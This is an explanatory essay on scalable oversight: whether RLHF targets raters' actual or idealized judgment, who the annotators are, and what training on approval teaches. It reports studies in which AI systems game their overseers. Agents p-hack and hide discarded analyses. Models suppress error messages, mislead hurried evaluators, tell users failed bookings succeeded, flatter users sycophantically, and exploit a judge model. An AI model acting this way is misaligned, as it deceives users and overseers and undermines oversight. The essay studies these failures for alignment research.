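# Actual approval or idealized judgment as the target of scalable oversight

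## What is the difference between actual approval and idealized judgment?

Much of the training of modern AI systems relies on human opinion. A developer shows people a system's outputs, records which ones they prefer, and adjusts the system to produce more like those. The overseer is the person or group whose evaluations train or check the system. Because overseers have limited time and knowledge, a developer could aim for either their actual approval or their idealized judgment. Actual approval is the rating an overseer gives, or would give now, under ordinary limits. Idealized judgment is the verdict the same overseer would reach under better conditions that someone has specified, such as more time, more information, or competent help. The two coincide on easy tasks, such as judging whether a poem is about a goldfish, where further study would not change the answer, but they differ when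 the work is hard to check.

### How training on ratings works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow requests. Second, hired annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers use these choices to train a reward model to predict what annotators will prefer. The reward model gives each response to a prompt a single numerical score. Third, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters towards the kind of response that scores well.

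The usual recipe for the reward model comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option that scores two points higher than the other has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

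That formula does not account for whether either response is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, and a labeler may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Lambert adds that the chosen response only has to be preferred to the other one shown, so both may be incorrect. He calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective".

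People train this way anyway because recognizing good work is usually easier than producing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of software bugs. Once somebody points to the line and the input that breaks it, confirming a bug takes far less effort than finding it. When a computer can check the work, as with code that must pass tests, developers can reward correct results directly instead of relying on human opinion. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that includes such automatic rewards, though it still matters most for the qualities that no program can score.

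As AI progresses, it can attempt harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that unaided people can evaluate stays the same. Leike draws these two levels of difficulty as lines on a graph and expects RLHF to start failing around the point where they cross. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the tasks beyond that point as ones without clear criteria for success, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Systematic flaws matter because annotators' random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings, but the mistakes they share do not, and training can push a system towards errors that they all miss.

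Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, a name that also covers the methods proposed for dealing with it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. So there can be too much work to check, or the work can be too hard to check, and often both are true.

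### A report that passes

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) motivates its work with the example of an AI agent that carries out a social-science project. Nobody thinks to tell such an agent not to compute hundreds of subpopulation statistics and then write up the most surprising one.

Suppose a government office asks an agent whether a job-training program raised earnings. The agent finds no overall effect, so it tries 200 subgroups and finds a striking result for single parents over forty at one site, with a p-value of 0.003. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the program does nothing.) Its report describes that one analysis accurately and leaves out the other 199. The overseer reads the report for twenty minutes and approves it. If the overseer had spent a week going through the agent's logs with a statistician, they would have discovered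 the search.

The omission ruins the finding because, even if the program had no effect on anybody and the 200 tests were independent, about ten of them would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold, and the chance of at least one p-value of 0.003 or lower would be about 45%. Real subgroups overlap, which changes that chance somewhat, but the result is still roughly what one would expect if the program did nothing and the agent ran 200 tests.

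Agents do behave like this when the request encourages it. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier coding agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported statistically significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for a test fixed in advance. It happens in commercial work too. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes sessions in which staff wanted positive results from product tests and an agent helped by recommending tricks such as removing the readings from unfavorable days.

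### From twenty minutes to unlimited reflection

An overseer who gives a rating now, after twenty minutes with the report, can catch a conclusion that does not follow from the table, a missing comparison group, or perhaps a badly chosen test, but cannot see which other analyses were tried. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested a similar situation in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. Each of their agents fitted 100 versions of an analysis and reported one. Reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training then read a structured summary of the reported version, about as detailed as a published paper, and looked for any major methodological error. A majority of reviewers passed 31 of the 40 analyses they saw. Yet the researchers had primed the agents with opposing beliefs, and agents on opposite sides tended to reach opposing conclusions from the same data. Many of those analyses probably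 were defensible when taken singly, so it would be unfair to call the reviewers careless. The bias lay partly in which analyses the agents tried and partly in which one they reported, and the summary covered neither.

**The rating after a few hours.** The overseer can now rerun the agent's code, which will return 0.003 again. The overseer might also question the cutoff of forty, try thirty-five, look at the other sites and find that the effect disappears. That is good reason for suspicion, but the overseer still doesn't know how many tests the agent ran, and can't learn it by rereading a report that omits the number. Having more time is different from having more information, though the phrase "on reflection" tends to conflate them.

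**The rating with expert or AI help.** A statistician would ask for the logs, which, if complete, would show whether the agent chose its analysis because the result looked good. Without logs, the statistician could use a method from Gunsilius and colleagues. They reset the agent and rerun it on many random subsamples of the data to see whether it picks the same analysis more often when that analysis happens to look good. From the two selection rates, they compute a multiplier for the reported p-value. In their simulated job-program trials, the median multiplier was 19, which would raise the report's p-value from 0.003 to 0.057, above the significance threshold. Across 99 of those datasets, the correction cut the rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. It needed 640 reruns of the agent per dataset, and it assumes that the agent describes its own analysis truthfully.

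AI can help an overseer, but the overseer may simply defer to it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of people checking facts in AI outputs, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that an AI assistant made the checkers more accurate. But the checkers relied on it too much when it displayed its own explanation, confidence and verdict; showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. If an assistant confidently called the job-training report sound, its help might only lead the overseer to approve the report faster, in ten minutes instead of twenty. "What the overseer would say with AI help" can therefore mean many different verdicts unless we specify the help.

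Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the aim that human feedback on an output should be as good as if the human understood all the system's reasons for producing it and could reflect without limit on the right decision. These reasons include habits from training that the system could not put into words. This overseer would therefore know about the 199 discarded subgroups and about whatever in the agent's training made it favor a striking result over a dull one.

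Even this overseer might not know whether the program helps single parents over forty. If there are too few data to tell, more thought will not settle the question, and the office would have to run another trial. Similarly, the DeepMind document acknowledges that knowing everything the system knew does not help with harms the system did not foresee. Idealized judgment of this kind is the best verdict available from what the agent and the overseer have between them, but it can still be wrong.

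### Correcting beliefs and changing values

In all four cases the overseer wanted to find out whether the program works. The extra time and help changed only what the overseer believed about the agent's conduct and the report's value. Leike wants scalable oversight to help in the same way, with machines taking over the cognitive labor of evaluation so that people can concentrate on expressing their preferences.

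The staff in the product-testing sessions are a different case. Some of them asked the agent whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect, or whether there was a valid reason to drop an inconvenient date. They knew about the search because they had ordered it. Even with complete logs, a statistician and a free month, many might still approve of the result, because they wanted a positive one. Some would change their minds if they learned that a useless feature would hurt them later, so correcting their beliefs would be enough. Others will have moved to a new job by then, so the idealization would have to change what they care about for them to reject the result.

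Improving a person's values is much more to ask of a procedure than correcting their beliefs. A belief can be checked against something outside the person, such as whether the logs show 200 subgroups, but there is no obvious way to check whether a changed value is an improvement. If one way of reflecting leaves somebody caring more about honesty and another leaves the same person caring more about loyalty to the team, it is not clear which change is the improvement. A few extra hours of thought seldom raise this problem, since people mostly still want what they wanted before. Unlimited reflection could well raise it, because a person who thinks for long enough may come to care about different things.

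It is sometimes unclear whether a rater's approval reflects a mistake or a preference. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that raters have biases they would not endorse on deeper reflection, and suggests that one of them leads people to favor responses that match their own worldview. Raters might favor these responses because they misjudge their quality, which better information would correct, or simply because they enjoy them.

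### The stated target and the training signal

A developer can announce any of these targets, but training uses the ratings the developer actually collects. Suppose the company behind the job-training agent says it trains for reports that a careful expert would endorse, and gives its annotators twenty minutes per report. Its stated target is an idealized judgment, but its training signal is the annotators' actual approval or, in RLHF, a reward model's prediction of that approval, which is one step further removed. An agent that learned to search widely but report only a narrow part of what it found would get excellent training scores while doing badly on the stated target.

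The more ambitious proposals also have this gap. An approval-directed agent picks the action it expects its overseer would rate highest after thinking it over, but if it learns from examples, those examples must be ratings that somebody actually gave. HCH, an imagined person who answers questions with the help of copies who have the same help, can define a target, but a real system would have to train on an approximation of it. Debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides in the hope of drawing out what a far better-informed judge would conclude, but it trains on the verdict of the weaker judge who is present. Sometimes the gap is deliberate, as when Bowkis and colleagues discuss training on tasks that people can check and relying on the good behavior to carry over to tasks they can't. They point out that nobody can directly measure whether it has carried over without some way to evaluate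 the harder tasks.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. Li and colleagues mention a similar large-scale training method in mathematics, in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. For open-ended work such as the job-training report, the public record suggests that labs use more conventional preference ratings, some from people and some from models standing in for them. Lambert notes that the proportion of each in the latest systems is unknown.

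## Whose judgments does preference training use?

The people who rate a system's outputs are usually not its principals, the people it should serve. A chatbot's principals are the user, the developer, and arguably the public, whom its answers also affect. In ordinary preference training, a user writes a prompt, the developer's researchers write rating instructions, and a hired annotator rates the responses, often without knowing how the user planned to use the answer.

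### The annotators behind InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT models are old now, but their training is unusually well documented. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The researchers flagged sensitive texts and ranked sample responses themselves, then favored candidates who matched their answers roughly 75% of the time or more. They also graded candidates' responses to delicate prompts and asked which cultural groups the candidates felt able to spot sensitive speech for. The researchers wanted people who would notice harm to many kinds of people, but tested for this largely by measuring agreement with themselves.

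Annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, guessing the prompt writer's intention from the prompt alone. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled borderline cases in a shared chat room.

Annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. That is respectable, since researchers on an earlier summarization project agreed only about 73% of the time. A second group from the same vendors agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%, even though nobody had screened them.

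Researchers usually didn't resolve disagreements between annotators because they didn't see them. To save money, they sent most comparisons to a single annotator, and the reward model combined the annotators' differing preferences into a single score for each answer. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators would prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the blunt answer scores about 0.41 points higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40). Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards bluntness with all users, including those who, like the other 40 annotators, would prefer the gentle answer.

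Some ratings may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of survey research in which people without an opinion made one up when asked. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. So a developer's choice of which annotators to discard fairly often changes what counts as harmful.

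Ouyang and colleagues named three groups whose preferences had shaped their models. The first was the annotators, whose preferences reflected their instructions and the fact that this was paid work. The second was the researchers themselves, who wrote those instructions. The third was OpenAI's customers, whose prompts the models were trained on. These customers had mostly come off a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. The researchers noted that a customer's interests can differ from a user's, as when a company wants a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

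### Whose opinions the models reflect

If annotators' views carry over into a model, a survey might detect them. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups in the US population. For each question, they measured how far along the scale of options the model's answers would have to move to match a group's, and converted this distance into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is an exact match. If everyone in a group chose "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always chose the next option down would score 0.67, and one that always chose "not at all" would score 0.

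Each of the 60 groups resembled the US public more closely than any model did. OpenAI's base models, which had no feedback training, came closest to moderate and lower-income people, while its feedback-tuned models came closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people. The feedback-tuned text-davinci-003 matched every group on the political scale less well than the base model davinci did, but the drop was smallest for liberals. The match fell from 0.774 to 0.721 for liberals and from 0.772 to 0.661 for very conservative people. It fell partly because text-davinci-003 put nearly all its probability on one answer to most questions, including an approval rating above 99% for Joe Biden, whereas real liberals disagree with one another.

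Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the favored groups resembled InstructGPT's annotators. Of the 19 annotators who had answered a voluntary survey, 17 had a university degree and none was 65 or over, an age group that all nine models represented poorly. The resemblance is suggestive, but OpenAI had not published who annotated its production models, so the researchers did not claim to have recovered the annotators' views. A feedback-tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, showed no such shift. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) scored seven open reward models on questions from the same polls and found that they best matched people from the American South with less formal education. The political and social tilt from preference training evidently varies by model and probably depends on the model's data.

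*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether the choice of raters matters. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 models on subjects they chose and rate the replies. The ranking of models changed with the sample. One model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and another gained seven in Africa. The researchers also let random groups of participants pick a model for everyone else. The population as a whole tended to get a model it rated higher when 100 white Americans chose than when a representative 100 did, but non-white people ended up worse off. Better sampling could not have satisfied everyone either, since even the most popular model among Americans was a participant's favorite only 45% of the time when it appeared beside up to three others.

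### Who rates now

Contract annotation has become a large industry. The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. One of them, who worked on Gemini, had 30 minutes per task until her employer cut it to 15, according to Guardian reporting quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes more. A Google spokesperson quoted by Futurism said such ratings help measure how well the company's systems work but do not directly affect its models.

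For specialized work, developers can have experts write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a model check each response against it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes how rubrics have spread from evaluation into training for tasks that no program can score. For the job-training report, a statistician could add the criterion "states how many subgroups the agent tested", and every report that left this out would lose points, even if the grader was in a hurry. A rubric can therefore bring some of an expert's considered judgment into training, but only about faults the expert foresaw.

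Grading with a model is also cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model graded answers against expert-curated criteria, about seven per prompt on average, and the grading for a small training run cost about $12. Sometimes a model writes the criteria too. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI models to turn reference answers in medicine and science into 7 to 20 criteria per question, because rubrics by human experts were scarce.

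Developers can also replace the annotators' comparisons with those of an AI judge that applies written principles, a method called constitutional AI. The principles are the developer's, but applying them still requires deciding what a word like "harmful" covers in a given case. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the AI judge bases that decision on its training text, which mixes community standards with independent moral thinking. Using an AI judge therefore makes it harder to tell whose judgment the training uses.

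Comparing language models with human annotators gives some idea of whose judgments preference training uses. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) makes this comparison for content moderation. On three of its four datasets, the models came closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and were furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa; on the fourth, the pattern varied by model. Average scores can hide such biases. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), leading reward models favored stereotypes about gender and profession but disfavored those about race and religion, so their overall bias score was near zero.

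OpenAI sets out its principles in its Model Spec, which it calls a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the Spec with public views. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked responses to 5 to 20 sensitive prompts, and a model ranked the same responses by applying the Spec. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI's staff and models turned the disagreements into proposals, and after an internal review the company adopted some and set others aside. OpenAI did not check the final wording with the participants, and it acknowledged that they had judged examples in isolation and needed more time to deliberate.

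### Two gaps

That exercise brought in some of the public, but it still collected their first reactions. Whether the rater is the principal and whether the rating is a considered one are separate matters, and they give four combinations:

| | Judgment given now | Judgment after more time, information or help |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone else judges for the principal** | A contractor ranks responses to a stranger's prompt | An expert tester spends a long time with a model before release |
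| **The principal judges** | A ChatGPT user clicks thumbs-up on a reply | The same user's verdict after seeing how the advice turned out |

Most preference data belongs in the top left. Data for the bottom right is the hardest to collect, since the user may take months to learn how the advice turned out, or may never connect the outcome with the chatbot.

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows that training on users' own judgments can still miss what they would approve on reflection. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users were rating replies to their own messages, so no annotator had to guess what they wanted. In a small trial before launch, users seemed to like the new model. But it flattered people, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and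 OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI thinks the thumbs ratings probably contributed to the problem. Nobody asked users for a considered verdict, so OpenAI inferred, partly from early feedback, that the update served them badly.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. They had spent much longer with it than a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the company overruled them because users had rated the model well. Following the testers would have been the better decision, but it would also have replaced the users' judgment with the considered judgment of OpenAI's staff, who had absorbed the company's Model Spec. The testers' unease served the users in this case, but some testers were mainly worried about the model's tone, and staff and users could disagree about tone even after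 careful thought.

Even one person can give different answers about what they value in a response. Before talking to any model, participants in Kirk and colleagues' study rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response. The researchers caution that the task's design may explain part of this mismatch. Still, a developer who wanted to train on "what the user wants" would have to choose between the ratings and the later reasons.

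### Annotators as agents

A developer might reply that a demographic skew among annotators is no fault in itself, because annotators aren't supposed to supply their own judgment. Building inspectors, similarly, apply the building code and don't need to be representative of the people who live in the buildings. On this view, which Coyne calls the extension model of annotation, annotators extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule them at will.

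The reply works when the developer is the principal, the instructions settle most cases, and somebody checks the results. A company that wants its support bot to follow its refund policy can meet all three conditions. InstructGPT met them in part, since the researchers chose annotators for agreement with them and answered the annotators' questions. But Coyne points out that the instructions asked for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs without making clear whether annotators should apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, the guiding question was which output the annotator would rather receive. That is a matter of personal preference, as if an inspector's code left every hard case to the inspector's taste. The designers may also lack a single view for agents to apply, if they disagree among themselves as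 often as the researchers on the summarization project did.

The reply fails when the principal is the public, because annotators can stand in for the public only if they are free to disagree with the company, and screening them for agreement removes that freedom. Coyne warns that a developer who claims public backing while keeping control can appear to shed responsibility for harms, even though most of that responsibility is still the developer's. Users are an intermediate case. An annotator can act as a user's agent when the prompt makes the request clear, as with a translation, but has little information to work from when a user asks whether to leave a job.

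Annotators who follow instructions faithfully also reproduce any faults in them. The researchers behind InstructGPT told annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data. For the final evaluations, they reversed the order, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. They had left difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request for later work, so the annotators had applied priorities that the researchers did not hold.

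## What does a system learn when it is trained to win approval?

All raters make mistakes, whether they are contractors, users or a company's own experts, and a training algorithm treats a mistaken rating the same as a correct one. If raters regularly approve a certain kind of wrong answer, training makes it more common, along with the right answers they approve. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the model has no concept of a rater.

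### Selecting on a flawed score

The approval an answer receives is A = V + E, where V is the answer's true value and E is the judge's error. An answer can win high approval by being good, by benefiting from a large error, or by some of each. Picking the answer with the highest A therefore selects for both V and E.

Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variance 1 for value and 4 for error. Approval then has variance 5, so its standard deviation is about 2.24. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the most approved of 100 answers scores about 2.51 × 2.24 = 5.6. The expected value of an answer with approval A is

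E[V | A] = A × 1 / (1 + 4),

which comes to about 1.1. The other 4.5 points are error. A judge who made no errors would have found an answer worth about 2.5 among the same 100.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) states the general rule that a selected answer's score divides between value and noise in proportion to their variances. Searching through more answers still helps under these assumptions. The most approved of 10,000 answers scores about 8.6, of which 1.7 is value, so the developer gets a better answer but overestimates it by more.

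The result can be much worse if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a normal curve. As a crude example, suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains something that adds 20 points to its approval whatever its value, such as an invented citation that raters never check. Among 100 answers, there is only about a 10% chance of finding such an answer, and the winner's average value falls from 1.1 to about 1.0. Among 10,000 answers, there will be about ten, and one of them will almost certainly win. The judge is then in effect choosing the best of those ten, so the winner's average value is only about 0.7, lower than when the judge chose from 100 answers.

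When errors have a truly heavy tail, there is always a rarer and larger one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are independent of value and have sufficiently heavier tails, raising the approval threshold eventually brings the expected value of the answers that pass back down to the average of all answers. If the tails of the errors are light enough, the expected value of the passing answers rises without limit.

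Developers usually guard against selecting too strongly for high scores with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can also fail when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. A model could behave like the original nearly all the time and produce an output scoring above a large number t with probability c/t. Those outputs add roughly c to the average score, but the penalty shrinks towards zero as t grows. The two open reward models they examined appeared to have light tails, so this failure probably did not apply to them. However, the reassuring results for light tails assume that errors are independent of an output's true value, which probably wasn't the case for these models.

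Experiments have found that value can fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the 2022 study, which used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained against an imperfect copy of it. The gold score rose at first, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then declined. Independent normal errors cannot produce that decline, so the copy's errors must have been more systematic. For instance, longer answers might be better up to a point, but a reward model that had learned to favor length would keep rewarding it beyond that point.

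### Flattery, concealment, persuasion and lasting influence

An agent that evaluates a job-training program can win undeserved approval in several ways. It might flatter the overseer by praising the office for designing the program so well, which pleases the overseer without changing what they believe about the evidence, or by agreeing with whatever the overseer already thinks. It might conceal a fact that the overseer needs, such as the 199 discarded tests. It might persuade the overseer with reasons that make a wrong conclusion look right, perhaps a plausible story about why single parents over forty would benefit most. And if it works with the same office for months, it could change the overseer's later views, for example by supplying so many subgroup findings that the overseer stops asking about the overall effect.

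Complete logs would expose the concealment, and a statistician might see through the persuasion. Flattery can still win approval despite both safeguards if the overseer enjoys it. Lasting influence is the most troublesome for anyone who hopes to rely on idealized judgment, because the overseer's reflection would start from views the agent had already shaped.

Training can increase several of these at once. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase. It also made empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering more common on the study's Marketplace benchmark. Paltering means misleading people with statements that are literally true. The job-training report is an example, since it describes the one analysis accurately but misleads the reader.

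### Evaluators who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes concealment mathematically. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and an evaluator reads the log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log shows nothing about a package, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error.

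Suppose skipping the package is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because nobody knows to fix it. An evaluator who thinks 10% of silent logs hide a failure values a silent log at −0.5. The hidden failure then looks 3.5 points better than the visible one, though it is really 1 point worse, so training will favor suppressing errors. The incentive disappears only if the evaluator thinks more than 80% of silent logs hide a failure.

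Let G be the true value of everything the AI did, and G_obs the value an evaluator would expect after seeing only the visible part. If evaluators compare options by G_obs, ordinary RLHF trains the model to maximize G_obs instead of G. Lang and colleagues define two resulting failures, both relative to the behavior that maximizes G. In deceptive inflation, the model increases the evaluator's overestimates and so looks better. In overjustification, it reduces the evaluator's underestimates but does less good. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

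They proved that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the best-looking behavior is not the truly best one, provided that the same actions always produce the same log. A behavior's average apparent value minus its average true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. This difference is larger for the best-looking behavior than for the truly best one, because the best-looking behavior has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. It must therefore have more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

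A developer who knew what evaluators believed could try to correct for their mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. If the developer knows that the evaluators believed they saw a grasp, their approval is good evidence that they want grasping, and training can reward that instead of the appearance of it.

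Lang and colleagues tried such a correction in four toy versions of the installation problem, using simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF missed the best behavior in all four, and the corrected method found it in three, once by what they consider luck. The remaining difficulty is that a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the ratings reflect only an average of the evaluator's opinions of those two outcomes. Collecting more ratings would not separate them.

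Real people don't hold beliefs about every step of an AI's work, so Lang and Forré model beliefs about features, such as whether a hand is holding a ball or whether a proof is correct. The true value of the work is the sum of how much the evaluator cares about each feature, weighted by how far the feature is present. The evaluator's rating is the same sum, but weighted by how far the evaluator *believes* each feature is present. If the evaluator's beliefs about the examples vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur, the ratings determine the true values. The developer's model of those beliefs can be inexact, as long as it can represent whatever the correct model could.

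This would turn actual approval into an estimate of what the evaluator would say with accurate beliefs, which is a modest kind of idealized judgment. The approach is still theoretical. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models could supply the model of human beliefs, but they did not test this.

### Evaluators with a few minutes each

People can also miss errors that are in plain view. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 readers three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, together with the model's argument for it. Ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes to judge a program, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers compared these verdicts with gold labels, the answers they treated as correct. The gold labels for the passages came from readers with no time limit, and those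 for the programs came from about 34 tests per program.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on a reward learned from human verdicts on similar arguments and another on a reward learned from general chatbot comparisons. For programming, they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but approval did:

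| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators had not become lazier. But after RLHF, the reading models backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and the programs were harder to read. In one case, an evaluator could easily find the bug in a tidy program from before RLHF, which passed 58.3% of the full tests. The tangled program from after RLHF passed only 26.8% of them, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on the gold labels instead, the models misled people much less.

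In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these figures and concluded that major bugs had made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to exploitation. After correcting the bugs for one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The human study still shows that hurried evaluators can become much worse at spotting wrong answers when the answers change, but it is no longer good evidence that a standard RLHF pipeline changes answers in this way.

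### Training on users' thumbs

Carroll had also helped lead a study of that incentive, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The team repeatedly retrained a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to respond badly when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to try it. This resembles lasting influence, since the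 model's advice changed the state in which users gave their later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic.

They also varied how many users rewarded bad behavior. In a therapy-like setting, even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognize gullible or dependent users from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. An ordinary annotator would be harder to target, because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

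Filtering the training data sometimes helped. When another model removed harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped announcing false successes but learned to talk users out of their trips instead. Mixing in safety data improved the therapy model's benchmark scores but had little effect on its harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data.

The users in these experiments were all simulated, and the researchers designed them to be exploitable. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 involved real users, but there was no controlled comparison. OpenAI believes the thumbs ratings contributed to the model's sycophancy partly because they and the update's other changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The memory feature, which carries information about a user from one chat to the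 next, sometimes made the flattery worse.

OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would bring the training signal closer to a considered judgment, but the company would have to wait longer for the signal.

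### An AI judge that marks arithmetic

When the judge is a model and the task has checkable answers, a researcher can track both approval and accuracy throughout training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) did this with school mathematics problems. Judge hacking means learning to win approval through the judge's errors rather than by being right. Wang trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters against a fixed judge with 3 billion, which saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

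Over 150 training steps, the share of the model's answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the model's accuracy on 200 held-out problems fell from 33% to 25%. A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would have thought the model had improved greatly.

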